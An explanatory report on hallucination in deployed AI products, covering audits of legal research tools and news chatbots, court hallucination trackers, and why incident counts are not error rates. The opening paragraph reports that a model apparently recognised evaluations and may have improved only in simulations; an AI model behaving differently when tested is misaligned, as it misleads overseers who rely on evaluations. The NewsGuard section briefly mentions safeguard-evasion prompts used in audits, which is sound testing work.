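Even a before-and-after comparison is less informative if a model behaves differently during tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. So some of its improvement on simulated workplace tasks could be limited to simulations.

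## Failures in deployed products

Auditors have tested legal research tools and news chatbots through the same interfaces customers use, and courts have recorded many of the errors that reached them. A fix, usually retrieval, was often already in place, but errors continued or became harder to notice. Isolating the effect of a fix is much harder here than in a controlled study, because companies change their products without warning and courts rarely learn which tool a person used.

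### Legal research tools

In 2023, companies that sell legal databases began offering chatbots that search those databases before answering. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought that year, advertised that its assistant CoCounsel did not make up facts.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these products on 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools fail. Some were bar exam problems or questions about basic facts of cases, and others involved overturned rulings, disagreements between courts or false premises. People with legal expertise graded every response by hand, and an independent grader agreed with them on 85% of a sample.

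A response counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citations. The last column follows from the others:

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
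| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product that searches only the company's own articles on legal practice, hallucinated on as few questions as Lexis+ AI because it didn't fully answer most questions. If incomplete responses count as abstentions, its hallucination rate, *W*/(*W* + *A*), is 22%, compared with 49% for Lexis+ AI and 57% for Westlaw, so a law firm that chose the tool with the lowest rate would buy the one that answered the fewest questions properly.

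The baseline was GPT-4 without a database. All three products hallucinated on fewer questions than GPT-4, so retrieval probably helped. But the comparison favors the products, because Magesh and colleagues had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discouraged it from abstaining. When the two Thomson Reuters products did respond, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

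Answer length explains part of Westlaw's high rate. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement made the whole response count as hallucinated.

### Real cases, wrong law

Most of the hallucinations that Magesh and colleagues describe involve real cases. When they asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it named a real Virginia case that another judge had decided. LexisNexis kept its promise in the narrow sense that the citation led to a real document. Westlaw misreported a Supreme Court ruling about fraudulent loans as the opposite of what the Court had decided. It also presented a statement by a defendant, the company behind the game *Second Life*, as a court's finding.

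The same fix tended to fail for different reasons in Westlaw and Lexis+ AI. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated responses and 28% of Lexis+ AI's, while poor searches contributed to 20% of Westlaw's and 47% of Lexis+ AI's. A better search engine would therefore probably help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw.

One safeguard may even have hidden errors. Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product wrote its text first and added citations afterward, leaving out any case that Westlaw's own records flag as bad law. If so, the safeguard left the bad law in the answer but omitted the citation that could have alerted a lawyer to it. They had to infer this, since the companies publish little about how their products work.

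### The vendors' reply, and newer products

The first version of the Stanford study covered only Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. Many critics considered the comparison unfair, according to TaxProf Blog's *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates On Westlaw AI*. Thomson Reuters then gave access to its main product. LawNext (2024) reported that it hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of the LexisNexis tool. By then, LexisNexis had released a second version of its tool and was promising "hallucination-free" linked citations, though not perfection.

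Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, compared archived copies of legal tech vendors' web pages for LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026). LexisNexis had changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" in the title of a blog post, and several vendors had adopted the slogan "trust but verify". One lawyer who cited the "Hallucination-Free" claim to explain relying on Lexis+ AI was later fined $3,500.

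Charlotin notes that the vendors objected to the Stanford study but couldn't dispute that their products sometimes hallucinated. He calls its results outdated and considers today's tools much better, but he gives no new error rates. LexisNexis has since introduced another assistant, Protégé, and Thomson Reuters now promotes CoCounsel. No comparable public audit of these newer products seems to have appeared by late 2026.

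There is evidence that errors continue, but none on how often they occur. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* reports that in *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

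Harvey, another legal AI company, tested AI-written briefs and found errors that a citation check would miss. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that another court had set aside.

### Chatbots that stopped declining

News chatbots show what can happen when developers add retrieval and reduce abstention together. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tests leading chatbots on false claims about current events. It collects 30 responses from each chatbot, using three prompts for each of ten claims (Euronews, 2025). One prompt asks about the claim neutrally, one assumes it is true, and one is meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

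NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. The table adds the previous month's round, from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The share of false claims debunked is what remains after the other two columns:

| | Repeated the false claim | Did not respond | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
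| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard emphasizes that false answers nearly doubled, but correct answers also rose by 14 points. The margin of correct over false answers fell only slightly, from 33 points to 30. The change therefore did little harm overall if repeating a falsehood is only as bad as debunking one is good, but considerable harm if repeating one is worse. Answers also became less reliable, with accuracy on attempted questions falling from 74% to 65%.

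The July figures weaken the case for a steady decline. In a single month, false answers rose by 15 points, almost as much as in the whole year, although non-responses fell by only 5. June had also been much worse than July. The topics follow the news, so some rounds are probably harder than others. Comparing two Augusts can't separate the effect of harder topics from a change in the chatbots.

NewsGuard blames web search, which may return pages that propagandists wrote for chatbots to find when few reliable outlets cover a claim. A test with a clean collection of documents, such as the *Minecraft* wiki in DeclineCraft, can't reveal this risk. But Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers had also made chatbots decline fewer prompts, and the audit didn't test either change alone.

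Error rates also differed greatly between products. The Decoder reports that in August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in three of its 30 responses (10%) and Gemini in five of its 30 (16.67%). Perplexity, a search-based assistant, went from debunking every claim in 2024 to repeating almost half of them.

Later results look better. NewsGuard's average fell to 28.79% in January 2026, according to Elite Content Marketer, a website that collects AI statistics. In August 2026, journalists working with NewsGuard compared chatbots with what a person would have found using a search engine, a baseline the earlier audits lacked. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots failed less often.

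If anything, that comparison favored the search engines. A chatbot failed if its answer didn't challenge the false story at all, while a search engine failed only if every relevant link on the first page gave false information, so a user could still click on a false link on a page that passed. The test covered only foreign propaganda, though, so its results don't directly update the 35% figure.

### News answers with bad sources

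AI assistants can also get the news wrong in ways other than repeating false claims. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had professional journalists assess answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The study involved 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages.

AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. About 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy errors, including invented details and outdated information.

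Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming all four gave the same number of answers. Yet Gemini had one of the best scores in NewsGuard's August 2025 round. A chatbot can therefore be good at rejecting false stories but bad at citing sources, and a single audit of "news accuracy" might measure only one of these.

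The assistants did better than in an earlier BBC study, but the EBU cautions that results from many broadcasters are not directly comparable with results from one. The EBU study also did not test the assistants without web access, so it does not show how much retrieval changed their performance.

### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers responses to 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as asylum support. Fact checkers compared the responses with answers they had written themselves and checked whether each chatbot stayed consistent over time.

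Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the country. In a few cases, answers to the same question became clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

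When answers vary from day to day, someone checking an entitlement can be misinformed even if the same question gets a correct answer the next day. This variation also makes fixes harder to test, because a developer who asks each question once before an update and once after could mistake it for improvement. Repeating the questions for several days before and after the update would show how much the answers vary without any update.

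### Invented citations in court

Charlotin also runs the best-known record of AI errors in court, *AI Hallucination Cases*. According to its page, it lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations, and some in which AI use was only alleged. It doesn't try to cover all fake citations.

The tracker listed 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026, and 2,334 by late November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). This running total can only rise, but the quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline.

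Some of that decline may disappear as more cases are added to the record. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reports that the total was 2,184 on October 10. It rose by 150 over about the next six weeks, but only 117 cases belonged to the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions came from earlier quarters. Decisions also appear long after the research behind them. In *Farris*, the gap may have been as long as eight months.

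The types of errors may be changing too. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, fined a lawyer $2,500. The court said the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). The lawyer had named two legal research products among her sources, but the court didn't establish which tool had caused the errors.

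Professional training doesn't prevent every invented case either. In a British dispute, a senior Crown prosecutor cited a precedent that didn't exist. According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the precedent came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. The prosecutor would have been using a search engine, where a user might reasonably expect results to come from real documents.

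### Why the count is not an error rate

The number of recorded cases depends on people as well as models. As a rough account,

$$\text{recorded cases}=F\times a\times h\times m\times d$$

Here *F* is the number of court filings, *a* is the share that people draft with AI, and *h* is the share of those drafts with a hallucination. Of these errors, *m* is the share that the person filing misses, and *d* is the share of missed errors that end up in a decision Charlotin finds. Only the product of the five is known. If AI use rose from 2% to 8% of filings while hallucinations fell from 10% to 5% of drafts, and the other factors stayed the same, recorded cases would double even though the tools had improved.

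Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides the number of US cases with recorded AI hallucinations by all 40 million US cases since 2023 and gets one in 41,000. Clio, which sells software to lawyers, acknowledges that many errors go unnoticed. The larger problem is that most of the 40 million cases may have involved no AI, so the figure is of almost no use for estimating how often an AI tool invents a citation.

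The tracker can't be used to compare tools or users either. In October, Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers, of which only 117 named a tool. About 57 of these mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, and 30 to 40 mentioned a product made for lawyers. ChatGPT could be named most often because it makes more errors or because more lawyers use it.

People without a lawyer account for 64% of the entries in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). Lee warns that this share doesn't establish who makes errors more often. The tracker also includes suspected and disputed cases.

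Scientific papers provide a better denominator for a hallucination rate. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were hallucinated. That is at least 0.13% of the year's audited references, because the 111 million may include references from earlier papers. Nobody knows how many of the audited references an AI tool wrote, so this rate measures contamination of the literature rather than the reliability of a model.

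### Better models, more cases

The latest models rarely invent references when Queen and Zou repeat the old prompts. But Charlotin's quarterly figures show 1,390 cases in 2026, compared with about 940 in all earlier years. Both can be true because many people don't use the latest models, and more people now use AI for legal work.

Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 regressed significantly, inventing 6.57% of its citations. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so the figure may not describe the free models of late 2026.

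Newer models also wrote more citations per document. A model that writes eight citations per document and invents 6% of them produces about one fake for every two documents, while a model that writes 16 and invents 5% produces four fakes for every five documents. The second model has a lower error rate but creates more work for a court. Newer models cited less familiar cases too, which can take longer to verify.

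AI use has also grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That growth is too small to explain the rise in cases by itself. But people without lawyers make up most of the tracker's US entries, and there are no similar figures for how quickly their use has grown.

Many people don't check what they file. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to cite nonexistent cases again, then cited more at the end of the next sentence. Stanford CIS examined 114 of the tracker's cases involving lawyers and found that the lawyers overwhelmingly came from solo practices or small firms. These firms may have fewer people to check drafts or may use cheaper tools.

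Meanwhile, opposing parties and judges have learned to look for fake cases, which raises the number recorded even if nothing else changes. Fake cases are also easier to detect than misdescribed ones, since a free lookup tool can expose only the fakes. If models replaced fake cases with misdescribed ones, the tracker's count could fall while the total number of errors stayed the same. The present decline is consistent with either this shift or a real improvement.

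### What field evidence adds

Controlled studies can measure the effect of one fix, but usually not how people respond to it. The lawyer who relied on the LexisNexis promise may have checked less because the product seemed safe. If a tool halves the number of errors but its users check half as often, just as many errors could reach a court. None of the experiments on fine-tuning, steering or retrieval would detect this, because a grader reads every answer.

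Audits of products also cover things that researchers rarely study in the laboratory, such as Westlaw's apparent citation filter and websites that propagandists design for chatbots. But auditors can't turn off one part of a product to measure its effect.

Records of harm rarely include over-abstention. A court may write a decision about a fake case, but not about a tool that declined to help, so a product that answered nothing would score well on an incident tracker. The Stanford audit could detect Ask Practical Law AI's incomplete answers only because it tested every product on the same questions.

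A company could combine the strengths of both approaches by running the old and new versions of its product on the same sample of real customer questions and having graders score the answers without knowing which version produced them. Legal research companies already have such questions, but outsiders don't. An independent retest of the Stanford audit would need new questions, because the vendors have seen the old ones and could have corrected those answers without making their products more reliable elsewhere.
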